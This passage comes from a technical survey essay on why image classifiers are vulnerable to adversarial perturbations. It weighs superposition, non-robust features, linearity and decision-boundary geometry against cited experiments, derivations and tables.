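A direct push of length 0.5 on the target would change its reading as much as the indirect push does, but a person would find the indirect push much harder to interpret. It changes no feature by more than 0.05, and the hundred features need have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. If the target is a shark's fin, the others might include brickwork, a cat's ear and the rim of a teapot, which would look like noise when added together. If the attacker chose the signs of the changes at random, the target's reading would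 typically move by only 0.05. The most efficient push of length 0.5 combines the direct and indirect pushes, changing the target by about 0.35 and each of the others by 0.035, and moves the reading by 0.71.

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account also relies on small effects adding up, but it doesn't explain why a trained network would have so many small, harmful weights. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, the weights from the inputs to the first output are 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on without superposition, and something like 1, ε, −ε, ε with it. The ε entries are a side effect of storing extra features. Unlike the weakness that Nakkiran created by overfitting a network to wrong labels, they can remain even with unlimited training data, because superposition is still the best solution for sparse features.

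### Changing the amount of superposition

Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of the features and attacked the resulting networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. Ordinary gradient attacks had trouble with very sparse inputs because most output units were zero and gave no gradient, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most harmful one.

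Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with a gradient attack, adding a little noise first so that fewer units were stuck at zero. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b holds the constants that suppress interference. A column of W has a length of about 1 if its feature is stored and near 0 if it isn't, so the sum of the squared weights approximates the number of stored features. Dividing that sum by 20, the number of dimensions, gives the features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data ranging from inputs with all features present to inputs with a tenth of them present. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and the correlation between the two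 was about 0.99 with Elhage and colleagues' calculated attack.

The one clear exception was that vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, two to a dimension. This is likely because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can't add up many small overlaps. Storing features in pairs involves more superposition than storing one per dimension, but less of the kind that an attacker exploits in the hundred-feature example.

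Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which makes the networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, since inputs with fewer active features leave more units at zero and ought to be harder to attack. They also ran the experiment in the other direction, keeping the data the same and training the networks on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. This adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined in detail, the average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training.

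The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the number of features per dimension does not fully explain robustness. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others. Elhage and colleagues had also found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but they needed attacks 80 per cent as large as the input to eliminate it.

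Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that adversarial training makes a network stop storing non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network but made 30 of the features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped all 70 weak features and no strong ones at all four sparsity levels, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

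This outcome is unsurprising because the attack could change each input by up to a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is several times the largest value a weak feature could have. The network also had no labels to predict, so "non-robust" meant only "weak". Still, the experiment shows how superposition could fall as a by-product of robustness. If a network becomes robust by dropping fragile features, its superposition will fall whether or not the overlap was harmful.

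### Indirect measurements in real networks

Nobody has a list of the features in a network trained on photographs, so researchers can't count them as they can in a toy model. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a large dictionary of learned directions, using only a few for each input. They trained autoencoders on an ordinary ResNet-18 and on three adversarially trained versions with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions allowed per input (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activity with less error.

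Gorton and Lewis infer that the robust networks have less superposition, because the autoencoder can miss more when a layer has more features. They could think of no other change that would lower the error. But adversarial training might also lower it by making a network ignore fine detail, so that its activity varies in fewer ways and is easier to reconstruct, even if the remaining features overlap as much as before. Applying a method that does not look for overlapping features, such as principal component analysis, would help to test this. If that method's error fell just as much, the autoencoder's lower error would be little evidence of reduced superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also judge that untested confounds limit what the autoencoder result shows.

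The more important experiment would be to change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. In a toy model, experimenters can do this by making the features sparser. They can't do the same with photographs, because they don't know the features and can't set how often each one appears. Gorton and Lewis therefore couldn't test whether less superposition would have made ResNet-18 more robust.

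The attacks did activate more of the autoencoder's directions, as the hundred-feature example would predict. In the last stage of ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 directions on average, while images attacked with PGD activated 351 and those attacked with FGSM only 128. Unusual images of any kind might activate extra directions, so random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether autoencoders capture the harmful part of a perturbation. In a vision transformer trained on captioned images, they replaced one layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The attacks still worked on 98 or 99 per cent of the images when the replacement was made at three of the four layers tested, and on 89 per cent at the other. Most of the harmful change therefore survives in directions that the autoencoder learned from ordinary images.

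A different measurement gives a less consistent picture. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated the share pᵢ of an autoencoder's total activity that belongs to each direction, and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

F is 50 if 50 directions are equally active, and smaller if a few of them dominate. In toy models where the true value of F was known, estimates from autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

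Adversarial training could raise this number to as much as twice its original value in networks that had to distinguish only two classes, and lower it by up to 60 per cent in networks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain effective features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one without it has to lose some.

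This contradicts the simple prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. It is weaker evidence against interference as a cause of vulnerability, because F measures how evenly activity is spread over the features, not how much they overlap. A robust network could store more features but arrange them so that their interference does less harm. Gorton and Lewis also used ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a ResNet-18 to have little spare capacity on that dataset.

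### Deriving the best perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues avoided having to find features by treating the classes as the features. In their artificial task, an input contains k groups of numbers, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. The network has two linear layers. An encoder, Wₑ, compresses the input x into m numbers, h = Wₑx, and the score for class c is w_c·h. When m is smaller than k, the class directions w_c can't all be perpendicular.

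In this task, unlike with photographs, anyone can recalculate the correct class after an attack by adding up the groups. Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

To push an input from class s towards class t, an attacker wants to raise the score of t relative to that of s. A perturbation δ changes this difference by

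(w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ = δ·Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

For a δ of fixed length, the dot product is largest when the two vectors are parallel, so the best perturbation is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). This is the earlier result for linear classifiers, carried back through the encoder. In the trained networks, the encoder also stored the evidence for each class c roughly along w_c. The best attack therefore changes that evidence in proportion to

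w_c·w_t − w_c·w_s,

which is the overlap of c with the target class minus its overlap with the original class.

Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, where w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and the attack is from class 1 to class 2. If w₃ = (0.71, 0.71), class 3 overlaps equally with both, and the best attack changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, 1 and 0. If w₃ = (0.71, −0.71), the proportions are −1, 1 and −1.41. The attack now changes the evidence for class 3 more than for class 1 or class 2, and someone who saw only the input could not tell why.

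Perturbations found by PGD closely matched the formula. Their cosine similarity with it was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random directions. Adding a ReLU to the output made no difference in the two larger settings. In another test with 90 classes, perturbations from the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, still had a similarity of 0.55.

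As Shi and colleagues note, the match does not by itself establish that superposition is the source of the vulnerability. PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient is built from the same weights that appear in the formula, so a close match is unsurprising. The formula also holds when the class directions are perpendicular.

Experiments that changed the overlap are better evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues also measured accuracy under attack while varying the number of classes and dimensions:

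| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also brings the largest totals closer together, which makes the task harder, so the fall in accuracy along each row has more than one possible cause. Comparing the two rows helps separate these causes. Although they had fewer classes to confuse, the crowded networks with eight classes in two dimensions kept only 11.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.2 per cent for the networks with ten classes in five dimensions.

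In a further test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not perturb that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

### Why perturbations would transfer

The formula depends on the class directions only through their overlaps, so if one network's internal directions are a rotated copy of another's, both networks have the same best input perturbation. Rotation does matter for attacks on the hidden layers, but Gupta and colleagues found that such attacks can still transfer between language models fine-tuned from the same Llama 3 model. The fine-tuned models' internal representations had remained closely aligned.

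Independently trained networks would share overlaps if the data favoured one arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tend to be active together. All inputs were independent in one version and came in correlated pairs in another. In the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together. For each version, they compared 45 pairs of networks trained from different random seeds. The table shows how similar the arrangements were for six classes in two dimensions, measured as the correlation between the two networks' sets of overlaps.

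| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangements | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

With independent inputs, any arrangement that separates the classes works, so each network learns its own, whereas with the ring, the data largely determine the arrangement except for its rotation. All these networks use superposition and are vulnerable, yet their perturbations transfer almost always in one case and hardly ever in another. Transfer therefore depends on whether networks overlap the same features, which could help explain why measured transfer between image models varies so widely.

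### Overlap between the classes of an image classifier

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow bottleneck layer just before the class scores. They measured how much each attack raised or lowered each class's score and compared these changes with the overlaps in the final weights. They left out the original and target classes, which would have matched trivially. One attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

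| Size of the bottleneck | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual effects on other classes | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell as the bottleneck widened on three other datasets, though on CIFAR-100 it fell only from 0.61 to 0.34. Two other architectures showed the same trend. One of them, ResNet-50, classified at least 94.5 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly at every width, so poor accuracy does not explain the trend.

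Overlap between class directions evidently shapes these attacks, but a high correlation is partly built into the measurement. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the bottleneck's values change with the pixels, and let w_c be the direction for class c. The gradient of class c's score is Jᵀw_c. A small attack from class s to class t roughly follows Jᵀ(w_t − w_s), so it changes class c's score by about w_c·JJᵀ(w_t − w_s). The prediction is w_c·(w_t − w_s). The two will correlate strongly whenever JJᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, whatever makes the network so sensitive to small changes.

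The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with overlap as the main cause. Widening the bottleneck cut the mean overlap by four-fifths and raised clean accuracy by 31.5 percentage points, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose much more, from 50.2 to 77.2 per cent, so Stevinson and colleagues infer that the vulnerability to attack is not just a general lack of capacity. That seems right, but the same figures suggest that something other than overlap in the final layer makes these networks vulnerable. One candidate is superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not vary.

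The effect also appears without an artificial bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with the usual 384 dimensions before the class scores, and increased the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. As they raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A common training setting can therefore crowd the classes into a few dimensions of a layer that has many more.

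Transformers trained from different seeds arranged the CIFAR-10 classes similarly, and the overlaps between classes had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds. Related classes such as cats and dogs tended to lie close together. The resemblance disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network already trained on millions of ImageNet pictures. That network reached almost perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its class directions were about equally spaced but in a different order each time. Stevinson and colleagues think the similar arrangements reflect which classes are hard for networks to tell apart, and none were still hard for the pretrained network. If shared overlaps in the final layer were the main reason for transfer, perturbations should transfer less well between such networks.

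### Sufficient cause or primary cause

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They argue that it could explain all the main facts about perturbations, including their noisy appearance, their transfer and the success of perturbation learning. It would also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy, since a network without superposition can store fewer features. They concede that they can't say how much superposition contributes without a way to change it in real networks.

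Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and they expect that weakness to be superposition mainly where a network has little capacity for its task. Elhage and colleagues also hesitated to say how far their result applied to real networks.

The narrower conclusion is much better supported. In the artificial task, adding overlap made attacks possible and removing it made them fail. Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for 3s and 7s shows that overlap isn't necessary, because it misclassified 99 per cent of perturbed digits although it has a single score and stores no list of features. It doesn't meet Stevinson and colleagues' definition of superposition, even though combining hundreds of pixel values into one number could be called an extreme kind of overlap.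 Their definition also requires that a decoder could approximately recover each feature, and nobody could recover hundreds of pixels from one score. If the definition were widened to include this case, superposition would just mean sensitivity to many inputs, and it would count as the cause of nearly every vulnerability.

### A shared rule instead of a shared picture

If interference is the cause, every perturbation follows the same rule. It changes each feature in proportion to that feature's overlap with the target class minus its overlap with the original class. The result depends on the two classes, on how the network has arranged its features and, in a deep network, on the image. Perturbations for two networks can therefore follow the rule exactly and still look unrelated. This was presumably the case for the networks trained on independent inputs, where only 5 per cent of attacks transferred.

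The rule also predicts the result of averaging over networks. If every class direction has length 1, the evidence in every network falls for the original class and rises for the target class, both by that network's value of 1 − w_s·w_t. For any other class, the sign of the change depends on how the network arranges its features. If networks arrange their features independently, those changes will tend to cancel in the average, leaving less of the original class and more of the target, which Menn and colleagues called masking and generation. Where the data force networks into similar arrangements, some of the interference will remain as well, and the average will contain features that seem unrelated to either class.

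The argmax networks would be good for testing this because their features are known exactly. One would average the perturbations that many networks produce for the same input, once with independent inputs and once with the ring. Only the ring should produce a consistent pattern in the evidence for classes other than the original and the target.

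## Judging whether shared structure shows a single cause

Superposition is one of several proposed causes of adversarial vulnerability, and for each, researchers have found shared structure in perturbations that seems to support it. But a shared pattern may be what fools the networks, a by-product of what fools them, or something the attack adds, so a proposed cause needs more evidence than a fit with the pattern.

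### Four tests of a proposed cause

A cause is sufficient if introducing it makes an otherwise robust network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues showed that superposition is sufficient in their artificial task. Such a result shows that a cause can make networks vulnerable, but not how often it does so in networks trained on photographs.

A cause is necessary if there is no vulnerability without it. One vulnerable network that lacks the proposed cause is enough to show that the cause isn't necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier of 3s and 7s is such a counterexample for superposition. If removing the cause from one network stops attacks from working, this shows only that the network had no other weakness within the attack's budget.

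Intervention is a more useful test for real networks, where several causes may each contribute. Researchers change the amount of the proposed cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether vulnerability changes. Gorton and Lewis did the reverse in ResNet-18, changing robustness and measuring superposition, so their experiment doesn't directly test whether superposition causes vulnerability. The non-robust features account partly passes this test. Crawford and colleagues trained a network on images meant to contain only robust features, and it resisted small attacks better but not larger ones. The linearity account does worse, because robustly trained networks are more linear around their test images than ordinary ones.

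The last test is whether an account can predict what a perturbation will look like before anyone runs the attack. The prediction has to come from something other than the network's gradient, because most attacks follow the gradient. Gorton and Lewis argue that a hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, in this case the lower autoencoder error in robust networks, even if someone later finds another explanation. That seems fair, but the hypothesis deserves less credit if rival accounts would have predicted the same result.

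### Four accounts of the same facts

Researchers more often defend an account by listing the facts it can explain. Menn and colleagues made such a list in 2022 that included transfer and the clearer gradients of adversarially trained networks. Gorton and Lewis list six phenomena and propose an explanation based on superposition. The table compares four accounts on the facts that appear most often in these lists.

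| Account | Existence of perturbations | Transfer | Clearer gradients after adversarial training | Perturbation learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Small changes add up over many pixels | Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights | Training penalises the total weight, so pixels that help little lose theirs | Perturbations follow the weights, which are built from training images |
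| Human-recognisable features | Attacks weaken or add features that people also use | Different networks rely on some of the same visible features | Training removes noise from the gradient and fills in missing parts | Perturbations contain faint but recognisable features of the target class |
| Non-robust features | Networks rely on predictive patterns that a small change can reverse | Networks learn the same patterns from similar data | Training discards patterns that people can't see | Perturbations contain patterns that also predict the class in clean images |
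| Superposition | Small changes to many overlapping features add up at the target | Similar data lead networks to overlap the same features | With less overlap, each unit responds to fewer unrelated features | Perturbations combine features that are useful for the task |

Every account has a plausible entry in every column, so we can't use these facts to determine which is right. Most of the entries are also explanations that researchers devised after they knew the facts. The value of such an explanation depends on whether its steps would have led to the same fact under a rival account. Menn and colleagues' explanation of the clearer gradients is detailed enough to check.

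### Why adversarial training would make gradients clearer

Menn and colleagues argue that adversarial training reduces both the noise and the gaps that they blame for hiding recognisable features in ordinary perturbations. If the gradient stays roughly the same across a small perturbation, the worst loss within an L2 budget of ε is about

L(x) + ε·|∇L(x)|,

where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the image, and the bars denote Euclidean length. Training against the worst case therefore shortens the gradient as well as lowering the ordinary loss. Noise makes the gradient longer without improving the network's answers, so training removes it.

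Shortening the gradient also spreads it more evenly. Take a linear classifier and two pixels that always have the same value, p, such as neighbouring pixels in a cock's crest. The pixels contribute 2p to the score whether their weights are (2, 0) or (1, 1). The two classifiers therefore give the same score on every training image, and ordinary training may produce either. But the squared length of the weights is 2² + 0² = 4 for (2, 0) and 1² + 1² = 2 for (1, 1). Training that shortens the gradient pushes the weights towards (1, 1), so the gradient shows both pixels of the crest instead of one.

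Menn and colleagues extend this to neural networks because many networks are piecewise linear. On their account, adversarial training has the same effect within a single network as averaging over many networks.

The two-pixel example also covers noise. Any weights of the form (1 + a, 1 − a) contribute 2p and have a squared length of 2 + 2a². When a = 1, the weights are (2, 0), so one pixel is missing from the gradient. When a = 2, the weights are (3, −1), which look like noise and have a squared length of 10. An L2 penalty discourages both the missing pixel and the noise because it favors weights with a smaller squared length.

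With an L-infinity budget, which is common in adversarial training, only half of the argument holds. The attacker's gain is ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, which is 2 for both (2, 0) and (1, 1), but 4 for (3, −1). Training would therefore still favor removing the noise, but not filling in the missing pixel. The assumption of a steady gradient is also doubtful for ordinary networks, because Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient changes substantially along a single FGSM step.

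The argument applies whether or not people can recognise the pattern. Two pixels in an invisible texture would get equal weights for the same reason as two pixels in a crest. The argument explains why the gradient would show more clearly whatever the network relies on. It explains why people recognise the result only if we also assume that the network relies on recognisable patterns, which is the point in dispute.

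Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and this does help to separate the accounts. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* that this happens especially on complex datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If training removed only useless noise, there would be no obvious reason for the drop. We would expect one if training discards patterns that help to predict the class, or if it reduces the number of features that a network can store. Menn and colleagues' account could explain the drop if training also removes some useful features, but that explanation comes from the other accounts.

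### A shared direction that contains nothing about the classes

Perturbations can also be proved to share a direction for a reason that none of the four accounts gives. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, consider training data that lie in a linear subspace P of the input space. If the input space has d dimensions and P has d − ℓ, the training inputs do not vary in the ℓ dimensions perpendicular to P. MNIST and CIFAR-10 come fairly close to this. On CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95 per cent of the variance.

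The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units and gives a single score, whose sign is the predicted class. Training adjusts only the weights into the hidden units. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a linear combination of the training inputs, all of which lie in P. The part of the weights perpendicular to P therefore keeps its random starting value. This part doesn't affect the score of any input in P, because its dot product with the input is zero, but it does affect the score once an attacker moves the input out of P.

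Call this untrained part rᵢ for hidden unit i. To lower a positive score, the attacker adds

z = α (sum of rᵢ over units with negative output weights − sum of rᵢ over units with positive output weights),

where α sets the size. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular when there are many more dimensions than vectors, so z raises the input of every unit that lowers the score and reduces the input of every unit that raises it. For a negative score, the attacker subtracts the same pattern.

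Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the random starting weights, this changes the label of any given input in P. The length of z need be no more than

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k) · √(d/ℓ),

where N(x) is the score and k is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current answer. The direction is the same for every input, and only the sign and the length vary. A singular value decomposition of these perturbations would find exactly one direction, which a researcher might easily mistake for something the network had learned. In fact it is a sum of random numbers that the computer drew before training began.

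The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), so for inputs of CIFAR-10's size it covers at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard this restriction as a limitation of their proof. The bound on the perturbation's length is loose. If half the dimensions are perpendicular to the data and a quarter of the units are active and oppose the answer, the bound is 64 times the score, which is small compared with the input only when d is large.

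Melamed and colleagues also ran experiments beyond these conditions. They trained three-layer networks on artificial data and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, and made the first layer's starting weights smaller. Unrestricted attacks and attacks restricted to directions outside the data's subspace then needed larger perturbations, while attacks restricted to that subspace needed perturbations of about the same size as before. This intervention indicates that the same network had at least two weaknesses, only one of which came from the untrained weights.

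What remains of a network's random starting weights after training probably doesn't explain most of the shared structure in image classifiers. These remnants are unrelated in networks with different starting weights, so a perturbation direction they caused should not transfer between the networks. But Gupta and colleagues found that universal perturbations transferred well between ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. Weight decay also shrinks the remnants by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, less than 1 per cent would remain after 100,000 steps.

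*GeoDetect* (2026) describes a related pattern in models that process both images and text. Attacks shifted the models' internal representations of images into directions in which clean images vary little, and also caused a marked shift along the 20 directions in which clean images vary most. An attack can evidently exploit both kinds of direction at once.

### Networks with random weights

Even an untrained network can be sensitive to small changes. A linear classifier with d random weights of variance 1/d has a weight vector of length about 1. Its score for an image x is typically about |x|/√d, and moving the image that far against the weights brings the score to zero. For a photograph with 150,528 values, that distance is about 0.26 per cent of the image's length.

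*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a similar result for convolutional networks with random weights. With probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the sign of the output. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, the step's length is again about 1/√d of the input's length, times a constant that depends on the architecture.

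The proof rests on three facts that hold with high probability. The score is at most some constant a, the gradient at the input has a length of at least C, and within a distance of 2a/C the gradient changes by at most C/3. The gradient therefore keeps a length of at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the score by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

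which is more than a, so the sign changes. Daniely and Mehalel then show that a single straight step is enough.

Several assumptions separate this result from the networks in practical use:

- The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.
- The number of layers is a fixed constant, and the output is one number whose sign gives the class.
- The number of channels (values per position) must not increase too much from one layer to the next.
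- Every layer, including the input, must have at least a constant times log n channels, where n is the number of positions.

Photographs may not meet the last condition. A colour image has three channels, and log n is about 10.8 for 224 × 224 positions, so the condition would hold only if the constant were below about 0.28. Daniely and Mehalel do not give its value.

An earlier theorem, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025), avoids some of these restrictions. It covers ReLU networks of constant depth and lets layers widen. The proof uses the fact that a random first layer is equally likely to have any orientation. Some rotations of the input make the output positive and others make it negative. In a space of many dimensions, almost every rotation is close to any set containing a substantial share of all rotations,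 so a small rotation is enough to change the sign. This proves that the perturbation exists but gives no way to find it, and the distance within which one is guaranteed is larger than in the 2026 theorem. Both theorems require many channels per position.

A random network has not learned any correct answers, so a change of sign is not a mistake in the usual sense. The theorems do show that extreme sensitivity does not require learned features, whether recognisable, non-robust or overlapping. Training might remove the sensitivity, but *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives some reason to think that it often doesn't. The paper proves that, for many standard architectures, the sum of the magnitudes of the gradient's components grows with √d at the start of training. In experiments, the dependence on d persisted after both ordinary and adversarial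 training, though strong regularisation weakened and eventually removed it. It persisted possibly because a network's gradients revert to something like their initial state away from the training images.

More recent measurements agree with the general trend. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the mean squared change needed to fool networks on one dataset fell from 0.000667 at a resolution of 64 to 0.0000432 at a resolution of 400. The typical change per pixel therefore shrank by a factor of 3.9. It would have shrunk by a factor of 6.25 if the perturbation's total L2 size had stayed the same, so the total size rose somewhat with resolution. The trend held across several datasets, architectures and defences. Any explanation of vulnerability must be consistent with this dependence on resolution, and linearity accounts for it most directly.

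### How perturbations can contain both training data and random patterns

These results may seem to conflict with Kumano and colleagues' proofs that perturbations are built from training images. They don't, because a trained network's weights have two parts. After plain gradient descent, the weights into a hidden unit are

w = w_start + Σₙ cₙxₙ,

where w_start is the random starting point, xₙ are the training inputs and cₙ are numbers that training determines. A perturbation that follows the gradient contains some of each part, in proportion to its size. If the learned part of a perturbation is three times as long as the random part and perpendicular to it, the learned part makes up 90 per cent of the squared length.

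Kumano and colleagues study settings in which the learned part determines the result, either because training goes on so long that the starting weights become negligible or because the network is very wide. Melamed and colleagues study only directions in which the learned part is zero. The theorems on random networks apply to untrained networks, which have no learned part.

The two parts would also behave differently in perturbation learning. A new classifier might well learn to use the random part during training, since it correlates with the labels. But clean images have no component in directions perpendicular to the data, so using that part could not help the classifier on the test. The success of perturbation learning therefore shows that perturbations contain something from the data, but does not rule out a random part as well. Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer, and a new network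 learned nothing from them. Random leftovers would behave this way, but so would weaknesses that come from overfitting.

In other proofs, the assumptions about the data guarantee that perturbations have class content. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) assumes that each class has one robust and one non-robust feature, each a fixed vector, and that every patch of an image contains one of them plus noise. When ordinary training makes a network rely mainly on the non-robust features, a perturbation replaces the original class's feature with another class's. The perturbation therefore combines masking and generation, although the features need not look like anything to a person.

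*Feature Purification* (2020) proves that, in certain tasks, ordinary training produces features that generalise well but are not robust. The network's accuracy under small attacks is close to zero even with weight decay and unlimited training data. In Melamed and colleagues' setting, weight decay does remove the vulnerability, because it shrinks the untrained weights that cause it. The two vulnerabilities are therefore unlikely to have the same cause.

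### Geometric accounts of 2025 and 2026

A single cause could still exist at a more general level. An image is vulnerable only if a decision boundary passes close to it, whatever caused the weakness. Several recent papers therefore try to explain the vulnerability by the shape of the regions that a network assigns to each class.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. To sample this region, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the probability of the class is high enough. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy, using the participation ratio

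(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. The ratio is n if the samples vary equally in n directions and not at all in the others. For a standard CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas for natural images of one class it was about 10. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to every class.

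In a simplified model of the argument, the class region is an ellipsoid. If it has few dimensions, its expected squared distance from a random point in CIFAR-10's input space is about 500 (a distance of about 22). If it has all 3,072 dimensions and a suitable size, the expected squared distance is about 50 (a distance of about 7). But an attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74, so this model does not explain why perturbations can be as small as they are.

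In a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attacks better had class regions with lower participation ratios, and random images were further from those regions. The ratio was still about 250 in the most robust networks. Samples from these networks sometimes looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, but only for the classes with the lowest ratios. Salvatore and colleagues think these results confirm two predictions of their account.

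But the two predictions are not independent. Random noise images vary equally in all 3,072 directions, so their participation ratio is close to the maximum before the search begins. If a network needs only a tiny change to assign noise to a class, the samples are still almost pure noise and the ratio stays high. A large change replaces much of the noise, so the ratio can fall. The measured dimension therefore depends partly on how far the search had to go, which is closely related to robustness. The evidence is also correlational, because none of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension directly. A better test would be to train a network to have smaller class regions without showing it any perturbed images.

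Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measure the decision boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they find the shortest perturbation that changes the network's classification, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also follow random directions within the space that these perturbations span.

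The distance to the boundary rose slowly and smoothly as the search added dimensions, and even the fiftieth perturbation of an ordinary network was hard to see. This counts against the early idea that adversarial images occupy small, isolated pockets, and against thin spikes in the boundary as the cause. It also counts against a strictly linear account, because a linear classifier with ten classes has only nine independent boundary directions around an image, so a search of this kind would run out after nine perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues' larger counts don't support the same conclusion, because they did not make each perturbation as short as possible.

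Adversarial training moved the boundaries further from the images and flattened them, and the training method affected the boundaries much more than the architecture did. Adversarial training also usually increased the variety of classes close to an image, and Paiton and colleagues suggest that the nearest classes became less related in meaning to the image's own. This is surprising, because the perturbations of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people. A perturbation can evidently resemble its target class even when that class is not closely related in meaning to the image's own.

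Ren and colleagues try to change the geometry directly by training a network one layer at a time, with a penalty that keeps the ratio of distances between classes to distances within classes close to a chosen value. These networks were about as accurate as ones trained in the usual way, and more resistant to FGSM and random noise. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of geometry, because training layer by layer could affect robustness for other reasons. The networks were also small and fully connected. A network can resist a one-step attack such as FGSM because its gradient is misleading near the image. An attack with many steps might then still succeed.

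These three papers describe where the boundaries lie better than they explain why training puts them there. Saying that a model is vulnerable because its boundaries are close to images in many directions nearly restates what vulnerability is. An explanation also has to identify something in the data or the training that brings the boundaries close.

### Whether the accounts describe one mechanism

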